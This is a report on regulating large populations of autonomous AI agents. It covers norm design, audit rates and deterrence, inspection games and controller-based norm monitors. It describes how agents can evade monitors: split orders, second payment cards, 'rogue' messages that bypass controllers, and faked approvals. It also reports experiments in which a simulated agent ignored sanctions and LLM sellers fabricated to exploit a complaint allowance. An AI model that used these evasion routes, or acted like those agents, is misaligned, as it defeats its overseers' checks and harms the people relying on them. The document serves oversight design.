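# Regulating large populations of autonomous agents: setting norms and verifying compliance

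## What a regulator of autonomous agents has to do

An autonomous agent is a software system or robot that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one, such as a program that books flights for its owner or a driverless taxi. Its operator is the person or company that deploys it and is legally responsible for it. The regulator, usually a public authority but sometimes an industry board or an online marketplace, has to set rules for what agents must, may or must not do and check whether they comply. A few inspectors could read every record from a dozen agents but not from millions, so lawyers, economists and computer scientists have proposed a range of other things to check.

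### Agents and their numbers

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, define an agent as a system that repeatedly plans a step towards its goal, acts with the tools it has and observes the outcome. A model that only answers a prompt does not run this loop. They note that self-driving cars, chess engines and rule-based automation systems do, but their report is about agents built on large language models, the text-producing programs behind modern chatbots. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, makes the same distinction by calling language models "copilots" and agents "autopilots". His opening example is Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025 and which typed, clicked and scrolled through a web browser to order groceries and book flights.

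The largest published count of agents comes from business software. In November, Microsoft (2026) reported that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its service for tracking them, since the launch in May. On an earnings call in July, Microsoft (2026) had put the figure at nearly 40 million across tens of thousands of companies, which works out at between 400 and 2,000 agents per company on average. Some operators have far more. Microsoft itself runs hundreds of thousands internally, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work* (2026). Fleets of robots are much smaller. When the American robotaxi company Waymo recalled all its driverless vehicles in November 2026, the recall covered 4,488 cars (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

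Forecasts are higher still. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents at once using today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion using a cheaper one. These are upper limits set by hardware, and demand may fall well short of them. Li and Bye also count agents differently from Microsoft. They count each continuously running session of a model as one agent, whereas an agent in a company's register may sit idle for weeks or run in many sessions at the same time. A regulator has to choose a unit before it can say how many agents it is responsible for.

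### Four jobs

Suppose a company lets 1,000 software agents buy its office supplies, and a rule forbids them to spend more than 500 euros without a person's approval. Regulating these agents involves four jobs: stating the norm, choosing control indicators, verifying compliance and responding to violations.

A norm is a rule about what agents must, may or must not do, and agents are able to break it. Two careful inspectors could apply the rule about 500 euros differently, because it leaves unclear whether the limit covers one order or a whole day's orders, whether tax and delivery count, and whether a manager who told the agent in January to buy whatever the office needs has approved a purchase in June. Under this wording, an agent that buys 900 euros' worth of chairs in two orders of 450 has arguably complied. A tighter version would forbid an agent to place orders with one seller on one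 day worth more than 500 euros in total, including tax and delivery, unless a named person approved that seller and that amount beforehand. A program could test payment records against this version, and computer scientists have designed formal languages for writing norms so that programs can check compliance.

The norm also has to bind someone who can bear the consequences. In *Regulated MAS* (multi-agent systems), Noriega, Chopra and colleagues compare the agent to an accountant who prepares a government filing. The business owner must still comply, and in commerce the rules likewise apply to the people whom agents represent. For the purchasing agents, the norm therefore has to bind the company.

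A control indicator is a measured quantity, with a threshold, that the regulator watches as a sign of whether agents are keeping the norm. If each agent makes 20 purchases a day, the company's agents make 20,000 between them. The regulator could count the unapproved purchases above 500 euros and investigate when they exceed one in every 1,000. The norm applies to every purchase, but the indicator measures the whole population, so an agent can break the norm without triggering an investigation. A single agent that broke it with all 20 of its daily purchases would bring the figure to exactly one in 1,000, which does not exceed the threshold. Another plausible indicator is the share of purchases between 450 and 500 euros, which should rise if agents are splitting orders to stay under the limit. It would also rise if a popular phone went on sale at 479 euros. Such indicators help the regulator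 decide where to look, but they cannot establish whether a particular agent broke the rule.

Verification does have to settle that. A monitor handles most of the routine work. It is a program or person that compares recorded behaviour with the norm and gives a verdict. For the purchasing agents, the monitor would match each payment above the limit with an entry in the approval log, so errors in the log could make its verdict wrong. An audit is a closer examination of one agent, operator or system. For example, an inspector might phone the manager named in an approval and ask whether she gave it. Audits cost more than monitoring, so regulators usually audit only a sample. The audit probability is the chance that a given agent is audited in a given period.

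Payment companies have begun to build the records that this kind of checking needs. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a technical standard for purchases by agents, creates records that can show, if a transaction is disputed, what information each participant received. According to the headline of Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the protocol is "no help" when an agent buys something its owner did not approve. Even if such records provide good evidence of a violation, they do not settle who gets the money back.

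Responding to violations is therefore a separate task. The regulator could order the company to return the goods, cut off the agent's access to the payment system, fine the company or require a correction to the software. Punishing the agent itself achieves little. Reid and colleagues observe that agent identities are transient and that deterrents such as dismissal or liability do not apply to agents, so they want an identifiable party to be answerable for each one. Whether a fine deters that party depends on the size of the fine and the probability of an audit. A violation can also be a reason to change the rule. Noriega and colleagues describe a life cycle in which an authority issues a regulation, participants obey or break it, and the authority enforces, updates and eventually revokes it. If managers approve every request for 600 euros within two seconds, for example, the limit is probably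 too low, or the managers are not reviewing the requests.

### Blocking an action or punishing it

The purchasing agents' payment system could refuse any charge above 500 euros without an approval code. Computer scientists use the term regimentation for building the environment so that an agent cannot carry out the forbidden action. The alternative, enforcement, is to let violations happen, detect them and attach consequences. Noriega and colleagues, who credit the underlying distinction to Jones and Sergot, illustrate it with a bank. The bank's computers can prevent an account from going into overdraft, but they cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more money than the account holds, so the bank needs a rule and a penalty for cheques.

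Where regimentation works, it saves a great deal of checking because there are no violations to find. But it works only on actions that pass through the system the regulator or operator controls. An agent with a second payment card can avoid the block, and one that takes out a subscription at 60 euros a month has committed the company to 720 euros a year without making a large payment. A block also can't make exceptions. If a pipe bursts at night and the only available plumber charges 700 euros, the block stops a purchase that any manager would have excused the next morning.

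Regimentation still requires verification. Instead of checking the agents' behaviour, the regulator has to check that the block is sound and that all 1,000 agents pay through it. Reid and colleagues put this work in a separate category, "assurance", which covers activities that test whether controls work as intended. The controls themselves are either prevention controls, which act before a failure, or recovery controls, which detect a failure under way and limit the damage.

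### Checking an agent, an operator or a software version

An inspector can examine three things to check whether the purchasing agents comply. The first is a single agent's payments and approvals, which show what that agent did but little about the other 999, unless the agent is part of a large enough random sample.

Examining the operator means asking whether the company has a complete list of its agents, who is responsible for each, whether someone is on duty to approve purchases, and how long it keeps the logs. A register such as Agent 365 helps with this. Microsoft describes it as recording each agent's owner and tools and, on some platforms, what the agent did, and an administrator can revoke an agent's access. With tens of thousands of companies running tens of millions of agents, examining operators is a far smaller task than examining agents. But a well-run company can still have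 an agent that misbehaves, and a register cannot list agents that nobody has found.

The inspector can also test the software version, meaning the release that all the agents run. In a simulated shop, she could give it several hundred tasks in which the best product costs 510 euros and see how often it asks for approval. One series of tests then gives evidence about every agent running that release. This works because, as Reid and colleagues note, an operator can start many agents from one specification, but it also means that a single flaw repeats across all of them. Developers and researchers already evaluate agents at this level. For example, the *2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely deployed agent products, including their autonomy, evaluation and safety.

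The more alike two agents are, the more a regulator can learn about one by testing the other. Reid and colleagues divide an agent into the language model, the program that runs its loop (the "harness") and the added tools and memory (the "scaffold"). Two companies can license the same model and give it different tools, spending limits and instructions. A test of the developer's original version provides little evidence about an agent whose approval step a company has since switched off, and any update could make old results invalid.

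### How the work grows

The amount of work involved in checking depends on what the regulator counts. For some tasks, the work grows with the number of agents. If an audit takes one hour, auditing 1,000 purchasing agents once takes 1,000 hours, and auditing Microsoft's 50 million registered agents once would take about 28,000 inspectors a year, each working 1,800 hours.

Other tasks grow with the number of actions. At one minute per purchase, checking the company's 20,000 daily purchases by hand would take 42 people working eight-hour days. A computer could match the same payments with the approval log in seconds. Actions can multiply even when the number of agents hardly changes, and there are signs that actions are growing faster than agents. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of Microsoft's October 2026 earnings call, reports that the number of registered agents grew by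 more than 30% in one quarter. Over the same quarter, the number of agent activities that Microsoft's compliance software had "audited" rose fivefold, to 7.6 billion. At that volume, "audited" can hardly mean more than automatically logged and screened, and some of the rise may come from wider logging rather than from agents doing more. Kolt doubts that conventional monitoring and enforcement will be effective for agents that work at such speed and scale and whose decisions people cannot interpret.

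Interactions between agents cause the steepest growth in what a monitor has to check. Two purchasing agents could each buy half of a 900-euro order, and neither agent's records alone would show anything wrong. To catch this by comparing agents two at a time, a monitor has to consider every pair. N agents form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is 499,500 pairs for 1,000 agents. Doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

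| What the regulator checks | 1,000 agents | 2,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent, once a year | 1,000 a year | 2,000 a year |
| Each purchase, at 20 per agent per day | 20,000 a day | 40,000 a day |
| Each pair of agents, once | 499,500 | 1,999,000 |

The formula gives an upper limit for pairs, but the real burden is often lighter because most pairs of agents never deal with each other. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies in mid-2026, found that organisations rarely connect their agents by design, although agents can still affect one another through shared documents, calendars and code. Well-designed records also reduce the work. If the monitor sorts all purchases by seller and delivery address, the two halves of the split order appear next to each other, and it doesn't need to compare every pair of agents. But this works only for a trick the regulator has already thought of.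 Three agents could also divide the order between them, and 1,000 agents form more than 166 million possible groups of three.

### Five questions for any scheme

Schemes for regulating agents come from fields as different as formal logic, securities law and factory inspection. We can compare them by asking five questions about each.

1. What is the norm? A spending limit in euros is easy to test against a record. A duty to buy "responsibly" leaves the checker to decide what it means.
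2. What evidence shows compliance? The company's own log is cheap to obtain and easy for the company to alter. A bank's record of the same payments is harder to tamper with, but it may not show who approved them.
3. Who checks? It could be the regulator, the operator, other agents or a third-party auditor, meaning a body separate from both regulator and operator that checks compliance and reports the result. Some recent proposals rely on an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that a government designates or licenses to assess AI systems against stated criteria.
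4. Who checks the checker? An auditor whose fee comes from the purchasing company has a reason to overlook missing approvals. One remedy is the back-check, in which somebody else independently repeats a sample of the auditor's examinations and compares the findings.
5. How does the work grow with the number of agents? The answer has to include the work that a scheme hands to operators, auditors or the agents themselves, since a regulator can keep its own budget flat while the total cost of checking goes on rising.

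## How much auditing a growing population needs

A regulator that oversees a million agents, too many to audit them all, can audit some at random and rely on the threat of a fine to keep the others compliant. But if the number of audits stays the same while the population grows, each agent is less likely to be audited, and the threat weakens.

### When the threat of an audit deters

Suppose that a violation is worth g to whoever decides whether to commit it, that every audit of a violator leads to a fine, and that the fine is F. With an audit probability of p, the expected fine is p times F. A decision-maker who cares only about money, and is neutral about risk, complies when

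pF ≥ g.

This is the deterrence condition, which follows the economist Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of crime as a weighing of gains against expected punishment. The gain, g, has to cover the same period as the audit, so if an inspector looks through a year of payments, g is what a year of violations would bring in.

A regulator that spreads K audits a year at random over N agents gives each agent an audit probability of K/N. Putting K/N in place of p and rearranging gives the largest population it can deter:

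N ≤ KF/g.

Suppose an agent gains 1,000 euros by breaking a rule, the fine is 20,000 euros, and the regulator can carry out 500 audits a year. The regulator can then deter at most 10,000 agents. At that number, each agent has a 5% chance of being audited, so the expected fine equals the gain. With a million agents, the chance falls to 0.05% and the expected fine to 10 euros. To restore deterrence, the regulator would need 50,000 audits a year or a fine of 2 million euros. In theory, a single audit a year would also deter them if the fine were 1 billion euros.

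### Why fines cannot keep rising

Operators cannot pay more than they own. To a company with assets of 300,000 euros, a fine of 2 million is no worse than a fine of 300,000. A company that expects to be fined could also put its agents in a subsidiary that owns very little.

Many laws also tie the penalty to the size of the offence. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, give two examples. China's export control authority fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover, and Virginia charges drivers who evade a toll the toll itself plus up to $100. If we count the exporter's whole turnover as gain, the Chinese rule deters only when the audit probability is at least 20% for the lowest fine or 10% for the highest. A driver who evades a $5 toll owes at most $105, so Virginia must catch at least about 4.8% of such evasions to deter them. When the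 law fixes the ratio of fine to gain, it also fixes the audit probability needed for deterrence, so the number of audits must grow in proportion to N.

Large fines are also expensive to impose. In *The Role of Warnings in Regulation*, Nyborg and Telle (2003) model a pollution regulator that must prepare evidence, take legal steps and possibly hire lawyers. If it spends too little on a case, it wins a smaller penalty than the law allows. A company facing a fine of 2 million euros will presumably fight harder than one facing 20,000.

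Finally, rare and enormous fines may deter less than the formula implies. Kleiman's report on crime control, *When Brute Force Fails* (2005), argues that random, delayed and severe punishment would work on perfectly rational offenders but works poorly on people who are impulsive, short-sighted or badly informed, and that a threat has no effect on those who don't perceive it. A company with a compliance department is probably closer to the rational offender than a burglar is, but a rise in its chance of an audit from 0.05% to 0.1% could deter it only if it noticed the change.

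### Fining the agent or its operator

The condition also assumes that whoever chooses the action minds the fine, which a software agent may not. In one experiment in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), which simulated a society of language-model agents, an agent called Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Anchor's profile told it to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict, not as something to avoid. Since nearly all the sanctions fell on one agent with an unusual profile, the experiment reveals little about how an agent instructed to save money would react, but it does show that an agent can read about a penalty without changing its behavior.

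A penalty can change a model's behaviour during training. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, call an agent "incentivized" towards a behaviour only if the training signal makes that behaviour more likely. By that definition, a fine imposed after release has no effect on the agent until somebody retrains it or rewrites its instructions. The operator can make those changes and also pays the fine, so g and F should normally be the operator's gain and the operator's fine.

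A regulator needs fewer audits when each company sets one policy for all its agents. Suppose a million agents belong to 1,000 companies with 1,000 agents each, and each company decides once whether its agents will respect a spending limit. If an audit of any one agent reveals the company's policy, the regulator can audit 5% of the companies with 50 audits, instead of 5% of the agents with 50,000. But the fine then has to offset the whole company's gain. If that gain is 1 million euros and the chance of an audit is 5%, the fine rises to 20 million euros per company, which some could not pay. Auditing one agent per company also fails for violations that nobody at the company decided on, such as those of an agent that misread its instructions.

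### Estimating, deterring and finding

A regulator that only wants to know how common violations are needs far fewer audits. If it audits n agents at random and finds that a share r of them violated the norm, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n).

The margin is widest when r is one half, where 400 audits give a margin of plus or minus 4.9 percentage points. Population size does not appear in the formula. A correction for small populations reduces the number of audits slightly, because a sample of 278 from 1,000 agents covers more than a quarter of them.

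If 1% of agents violate a norm, the chance that 300 random audits all miss them is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. After 300 clean audits, the regulator can therefore be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 1%. However, a population of a million could still contain almost 10,000 violators.

Deterrence requires more audits than a survey does because it depends on each agent's own chance of being audited, whereas every audit in a survey improves the same estimate. Finding every violator requires even more. If exactly one agent in a population of a million breaks the norm and nothing distinguishes it from the others, the regulator has to audit 950,000 agents for a 95% chance of finding it. The table uses the same gain and fine as before.

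| Agents | Audits to estimate the violation rate within 5 points | Audits to deter every agent | Audits to be sure of finding every violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 278 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 370 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 385 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 50,000,000 | 385 | 2,500,000 | 50,000,000 |

The advantage of estimation disappears if the regulator cares about the number of violators rather than their share. To be confident that a million agents include fewer than 100 violators, it has to show that the rate is below 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 audits that find no violations. For 10 million agents, the same limit takes about 300,000. Even estimating a rate requires a list of agents to sample from, and agents missing from the register can't be selected.

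### The inspection game

So far the regulator has followed a fixed plan, but in practice it may cut back on audits that find nothing. Game theorists study this problem as the inspection game. *Inspection games*, a survey by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), traces the field to the analysis of arms control in the 1960s and describes later applications to accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance.

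In the simplest version, an operator chooses whether to violate a norm while the regulator chooses whether to audit, and neither sees the other's choice. An audit costs the regulator c, and catching a violation is worth b to it.

| | Regulator audits | Regulator does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Operator violates | Operator: g − F; regulator: b − c | Operator: g; regulator: 0 |
| Operator complies | Operator: 0; regulator: −c | Operator: 0; regulator: 0 |

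If F is larger than g and b is larger than c, no pair of fixed choices is stable. When the operator always complies, the regulator saves money by not auditing. Once the regulator stops auditing, the operator gains by violating. That makes audits worthwhile again, and once they resume, the operator goes back to complying.

The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent between its two options. The operator is indifferent when pF = g, so the regulator audits with probability g/F. If the operator violates with probability q, an audit brings the regulator qb on average and costs c, so the regulator is indifferent when q = c/b. Suppose an audit costs 200 euros and catching a violation is worth 2,000. With the gain and fine from before, the regulator audits 5% of the time and the operator violates 10% of the time.

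If the fine doubles to 40,000 euros, the audit probability halves to 2.5%, but the violation rate stays at 10% because F does not appear in c/b. This result, in which a harsher fine reduces audits but not violations, is called the "paradox of penalties". The political scientist George Tsebelis applied the argument to crime. Agarwal and colleagues derive a similar result for one AI model that answers questions and another that audits the answers. In their equilibrium, the share of good answers depends on the auditor's rewards and costs, not on how severely the first model is punished.

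Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt Tsebelis's game with more detailed payoffs based on empirical studies and found that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) tries to resolve the paradox with evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread through a population. Even in the simple game, the paradox depends on whether the regulator keeps the fine. If it did, catching a violator would be worth b + F, the violation rate would fall to c/(b + F), and harsher fines would reduce violations. Nyborg and Telle believe that few agencies can add penalties to their own budgets, perhaps because doing so would damage their objectivity.

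A regulator can also escape the paradox by committing to an audit rate. If a law obliges it to audit slightly more than 5% of operators regardless of what it finds, a rational operator always complies. This is politically difficult because the regulator has to keep paying for audits that find no violations, and a finance ministry may well question the spending.

### A budget threshold that grows with the population

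Das, Yu and Zhang assume that the regulator can commit in this way. In their model, people or companies report something about themselves to obtain a payment. One of their examples is the American Supplemental Security Income programme, which pays monthly benefits only to applicants who report less than $2,000 in countable assets.

Each of n agents has a true type, and the types are ordered from lowest payment to highest. Before the agents report their types, the regulator announces an audit vector, which lists the probability of auditing a report of each type. An honest agent receives the payment for its true type. An agent that falsely reports type k receives pay(k) but expects to lose p(k) × pen(k), where p(k) is the audit probability and pen(k) the penalty for that report. The regulator might, for example, audit 20% of claims for the highest payment and none for the lowest, since no agent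 gains by lying to receive less.

When an audit vector allows several equilibria in the model, the regulator has to plan for the one that gives it the lowest payoff. In an example with two types, half the agents are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2, and the penalty for falsely claiming 2 is 4. If low-type agents are audited with probability p, each receives 1 for being honest and 2 − 4p on average for lying. They all lie when p is below one quarter and are all honest when it is above. At exactly one quarter the two options pay the same, so any mixture of honesty and lying is an equilibrium, and in the worst one the regulator's payoff is 0.25. Auditing slightly more raises that payoff to almost 1.875, so a regulator should leave a margin above the deterrence threshold.

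Das and colleagues then give the regulator a fixed budget of B audits and prove that there is a threshold, nβ, where

β = (highest payment − second-highest payment) / penalty for falsely claiming the highest.

If B is no larger than nβ, every audit policy has an equilibrium in which everyone claims the highest payment. This follows from the deterrence condition, because when all n agents make the same claim, the regulator can audit each with a probability of at most B/n. Agents entitled to the second-highest payment gain the least from lying, so if they profit, agents entitled to less do too. In the example, β is one quarter, so the threshold is 250 audits for 1,000 agents and 250,000 for a million.

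With a budget above the threshold, the regulator can eliminate this equilibrium by announcing that it will spend the whole budget on auditing the highest claims whenever there are more of them than the population should produce. If all 1,000 agents in the example are honest, only 500 claim the higher payment, and the regulator audits just over a quarter of them. It therefore carries out about 125 audits, although it needs the capacity for more than 250. With a capacity of 150, honesty would still be an equilibrium, but so would universal lying.

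Even a regulator with enough money may not want to make every agent honest. In simulations with three types of agent, Das and colleagues found that when most agents were entitled to the highest payment, the regulator did better by paying it to everyone than by auditing enough to expose the rest. Because the regulator had committed itself in advance, higher penalties and cheaper audits never made it worse off, unlike in the paradox of penalties.

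### Tipping points and concentrated enforcement

In *The Dynamics of Deterrence*, Kleiman and Kilmer (2009) study how a population can move from widespread violation to compliance when authorities can punish only a limited number of offenders. Using game theory and Monte Carlo simulations, they show that raising the chance of punishment for each violation can reduce the total amount of punishment. If the increase is large enough to tip the population into compliance, few violators are left to punish.

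Kleiman's blog post *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009) explains the mechanism with two people, Al and Bob. Complying with a rule costs each of them $10, the penalty for violating it is $15, and the authorities can punish only one person per round. If both violate, each has a 50% chance of punishment and expects to lose $7.50, which is less than the cost of complying. Al moves first and violates, knowing that Bob will then do the same. But if the authorities announce that they will punish Al whenever both violate, Al complies. If Bob then violated, he would be the only violator and certain to be punished, so he complies too. The result is full compliance without any punishment, and in theory the same announcement works for any number of people in a fixed order.

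"Dynamic concentration" applies this idea in stages. Suppose 1,000 operators all violate a norm, and the regulator knows it but can prosecute only ten a year. With the gain of 1,000 euros and the fine of 20,000, a 1% chance of prosecution deters nobody. If the regulator announces that it will prosecute only within a group of 200, the chance in that group rises to 5%, which is just enough to deter them. Once those 200 comply, the regulator adds another 200 to the group, and after five rounds all 1,000 comply. An operator that relapses on its own faces certain prosecution. Kleiman cites the probation programme HOPE and a crackdown on drug dealing in High Point as evidence that such schemes can work in practice.

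An agent that penalties do not deter, like Anchor, could wreck the scheme by using up the regulator's capacity to punish. If Al is first in the order and violates every time, he receives the only punishment available, and Bob can violate freely. The regulator would do better to put such an agent last or disconnect it.

Keeping a population compliant is much cheaper than restoring compliance. Nyborg and Telle describe a case with 1,000 firms in which compliance costs each firm $20,000 a year and the penalty from a prosecution is twice what the regulator spends on that prosecution. If every firm complies, a prosecution budget of just over $10,000 is enough to credibly threaten any single firm, and the regulator never has to spend it. If every firm violates, the regulator needs over $10 million to credibly threaten them all.

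Accidental violations can make the regulator lose control. Suppose that, in the same case, the regulator has $100,000 and each firm that intends to comply has a 0.8% chance of failing by mistake. The regulator loses control if more than ten firms fail in the same year, because the penalty for each then falls below the cost of complying. There is an 18% chance of this each year. If the regulator instead sends a warning first and prosecutes only firms that fail to correct the problem, a firm has to make two mistakes in a row to be prosecuted, and the chance of losing control becomes negligible.

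These savings depend on how the regulator detects violations. Nyborg and Telle assume that the regulator inspects every firm every year and lacks money only for prosecution, and they concede that warnings may be less useful where detection is the main problem. Dynamic concentration has the same weakness. If audits are the only way to detect violations, the first 200 operators keep complying only while they face a 5% audit probability. All ten audits therefore have to stay with them, and the group can never expand. Concentration helps a regulator of agents most when a cheap monitor or a control indicator already shows where the violations are.

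### Errors, clusters and unknown gains

If an audit detects a violation only with probability d, the deterrence condition becomes pdF ≥ g. With d at 80%, the regulator's 500 audits deter 8,000 agents instead of 10,000. Dishonest auditors would lower d further. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example for companies that hold personal data. An auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls, and detects a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time, has a 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% chance of catching a given fault. Over three annual audits, the chance rises to 1 − 0.68³, or 68.6%. The book concludes that regulators should improve detection or choose better targets instead of adding auditors. Its example only partly supports this advice, because perfect detection would raise the yearly chance from 32% to 40%, while inspecting all 20 controls would raise it to 80%. Improving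 detection is the better investment only if it costs much less than inspecting more controls, as may be true of automated checks.

The three-year figure also assumes that each audit has an independent chance of detecting the fault. If the auditor's test can never detect a particular fifth of faults, the probability of detecting a fault within three audits is 62.7%, and further audits cannot raise it above 80%.

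Audits can also report violations that did not happen. If a compliant agent fails an audit with probability f, it can be fined despite complying, and the deterrence condition becomes p(d − f)F ≥ g. With f at 5%, auditing 50,000 fully compliant agents would produce 2,500 undeserved fines, which is another reason to keep fines moderate. False alarms also bias surveys. With a true violation rate of 1% and the same error rates, about 5.75% of audits would report a violation. A larger sample would make this figure more precise but would not remove the bias, so the regulator has to estimate d and f separately and correct for them.

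Tolerating false alarms also lets some violations go unpunished. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) examines a marketplace in which language-model sellers lose reputation when buyers complain, but a small excess of complaints carries no penalty. The calculated harm from a perfectly rational liar that stays within this allowance rises from 0.023 to 0.088 when the detection probability drops to 30%, and to 0.125 when the rate of false complaints quadruples to 20%. Actual language models instructed to exploit the allowance exceeded it, fabricating at rates of 47% to 77%, and their reputations collapsed.

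Violations may also come in clusters. Nyborg and Telle's figure of 18% is based on the assumption that firms make mistakes independently, but copies of one software version can all fail on the same day. Clusters make a survey less precise if the auditor saves on travel or paperwork by visiting a few operators and checking many agents at each. Suppose the auditor checks 20 agents at each of 20 equally large operators, and each operator's agents either all comply or all violate. The 400 audits then provide only 20 independent observations, and the margin of error grows from about 5 percentage points to 22.

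Finally, the regulator rarely knows how much an operator would gain from a violation. If most operators would gain 1,000 euros but a few would gain 5,000, an audit probability of 5% may deter most of them, but deterring the few would take 25%. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), which models audits of whether AI companies have removed people's data from their models, assumes that the auditor knows the features of the model and the data that determine the company's payoff. It suggests that registers under the EU's AI Act and investigative powers under its data protection law could supply this information. Das and colleagues provide a learning method for a regulator that does not know how many agents of each type there are. The method's average shortfall against the best fixed audit policy shrinks towards zero over repeated rounds. But the regulator still has to know the payments and penalties,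 and every audit has to be accurate. They leave open how to handle audits with errors and populations small enough for one agent's report to matter.

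## Norm monitors in open multi-agent systems

A regulator can manage with few audits if a cheap monitor already shows where the violations are. Since the early 1990s, computer scientists have been designing such monitors for open multi-agent systems, in which different owners build the agents and agents can join or leave at any time. One example is an online marketplace that lets anyone connect a trading program. The operator of such a system usually can't read the agents' code. Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith point out in *Monitoring norms* that without the code, the operator can't prove in advance that an agent will comply. The operator can only check what the agent visibly does while it runs.

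### Writing a norm for a program to check

*Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems* (Criado, 2018) defines a norm by four parts: its type (obligation or prohibition), the action it concerns, the condition that activates it and the condition that ends it. In a smart home, for example, a norm might forbid opening a window from when the air conditioner turns on until it turns off. For an obligation, the ending condition is a deadline, and an agent that has not acted by then has violated the norm. A complete norm also has to specify whom it binds and what the sanction is, but Criado's norms bind every agent and leave sanctions to another part of the system.

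Minsky and Ungureanu, in *Law-Governed Interaction*, give an example that has all six parts. Many programs, called clients, share a database. Each query costs a client one unit of its budget, and a designated agent, which they call the regulator, hands out the units. Clients can also pass units to one another. To stop clients from hoarding units, the rules include this norm:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
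| Who is bound | Every client that holds units |
| Type | Obligation |
| Action | Send a query to the database |
| Trigger | The client receives units or sends a query |
| Deadline | Ten seconds later |
| Sanction | The client loses all its units, which go back to the regulator |

A program can apply this norm without judgement, but the result may surprise the norm's author. Suppose a client receives five units, then another five nine seconds later, and has sent no query. One second after that, the first deadline passes and the client loses all ten units, including the five it has just received.

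### One central monitor

The simplest way to apply such norms is to send every message through one program, a central coordinator. Yan, Nardin and colleagues note in *A Unified View on Regulation Management in Multi-Agent Systems* that this treats all agents consistently but does not scale. Minsky and Ungureanu assumed that a coordinator needs two milliseconds per message, which limits it to about 500 messages a second. If 1,000 agents each sent one message a second, the load would be twice that limit. Computers are much faster today, but the number of messages still grows with the number of agents while the coordinator's capacity stays the same. One overactive agent can also delay everyone else's messages, and if the coordinator fails, all regulated communication stops.

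Electronic institutions spread this work out. They are software environments in which agents can interact only through channels that the institution controls. *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018) describes a version in which each agent has its own "governor", a program that filters all its messages. At an auction, the governor could refuse a bid that arrives after the close. Giving each agent a governor removes the bottleneck, but whoever runs the institution has to pay for them all.

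### A controller beside every agent

Law-governed interaction, which Minsky developed with his students, also places a program between each agent and the network. These programs, called controllers, are generic. They can enforce any set of rules written in the right format, and all members of a group operate under the same set, called the law. Suppose a client with three units sends a query to the database:

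1. The client passes the query to its controller.
2. The controller looks up the client's control state, a small record that the client cannot change. Here it contains the number three.
3. The controller applies the law. Because the client has at least one unit, the controller subtracts one and forwards the query. If the client had none, the query would go no further.
4. The controller attaches a hash, a short code computed from the text of the law. The controller on the database's side accepts the message only if the hash matches that of its own law.
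5. The second controller applies the law to the arriving message and delivers the query.

Formally, the law is a function that takes an event, such as a message being sent, and the control state of the agent concerned, and returns a new control state and a list of operations to carry out. A controller can therefore apply the law without checking what other agents are doing.

These local decisions can still enforce a limit on the whole group. When one client gives two units to another, the first client's controller subtracts two before forwarding them and the second client's controller adds two, so the clients together can never send more queries than the regulator has issued units for. The same method could stop the two purchasing agents that split a 900-euro order. If the company issued 500 euros' worth of units per seller per day and every unapproved order used up units, the two agents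 together could not exceed the limit.

Some norms cannot be divided into budgets in this way. A ban on two agents coordinating their prices, for example, requires comparing what both agents do. Minsky and Ungureanu show that controllers can enforce any rule that a central coordinator can, if necessary by forwarding every message to one agent that keeps the full history. Forwarding everything to one agent brings back the bottleneck. But where norms are local, capacity grows with the population. If each of n agents has its own controller and traffic is evenly spread, the group can exchange about 500n messages a second, or 500,000 for 1,000 agents.

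### Trusting the controllers

Minsky and Ungureanu estimated that a controller on the agent's own machine would add only about 2% to the time a message takes over a long-distance network. But the agent's owner could tamper with it. If a trusted authority runs the controllers on distant machines instead, a message makes three long trips rather than one and takes about three times as long. An uncongested central coordinator would only double the time. Almost all of this delay comes from the extra trips. *Bracing Heterogeneous Distributed Systems via Built-in Frameworks* (Minsky, 2014), a later account of the method, reports that applying a common law takes around 50 microseconds, as measured in about 2000.

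Everyone in the group has to trust the controllers. Minsky argues that this is reasonable because controllers, like the compilers programmers rely on, are generic and can be tested thoroughly. He suggests that a trustworthy company could maintain them, possibly the one whose agents they control. That may suit a firm coordinating its own software, but a public regulator that accepted this arrangement would be letting the operator check itself. Where deliberate violations are a concern, Minsky and Ungureanu call for certifying both the controllers and the machines they run on. One examination of the controller software covers every copy, but the number of machines to certify may grow with the number of agents.

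Agents can also bypass their controllers by sending messages over an ordinary internet connection. Minsky calls this "rogue" communication and offers two remedies. On a private network, the administrator can block all messages that don't pass through a controller. Elsewhere, agents may have to use a controller because they need something available only under the law, such as a database that accepts queries only from controllers. This second remedy protects the database but would not stop an agent from sending a confidential file directly to a willing outsider.

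Finally, controllers observe only messages, so they cannot tell whether what a message reports is true. For example, a purchasing agent can report an approval nobody gave in a message that is itself lawful.

### Why some norms should stay breakable

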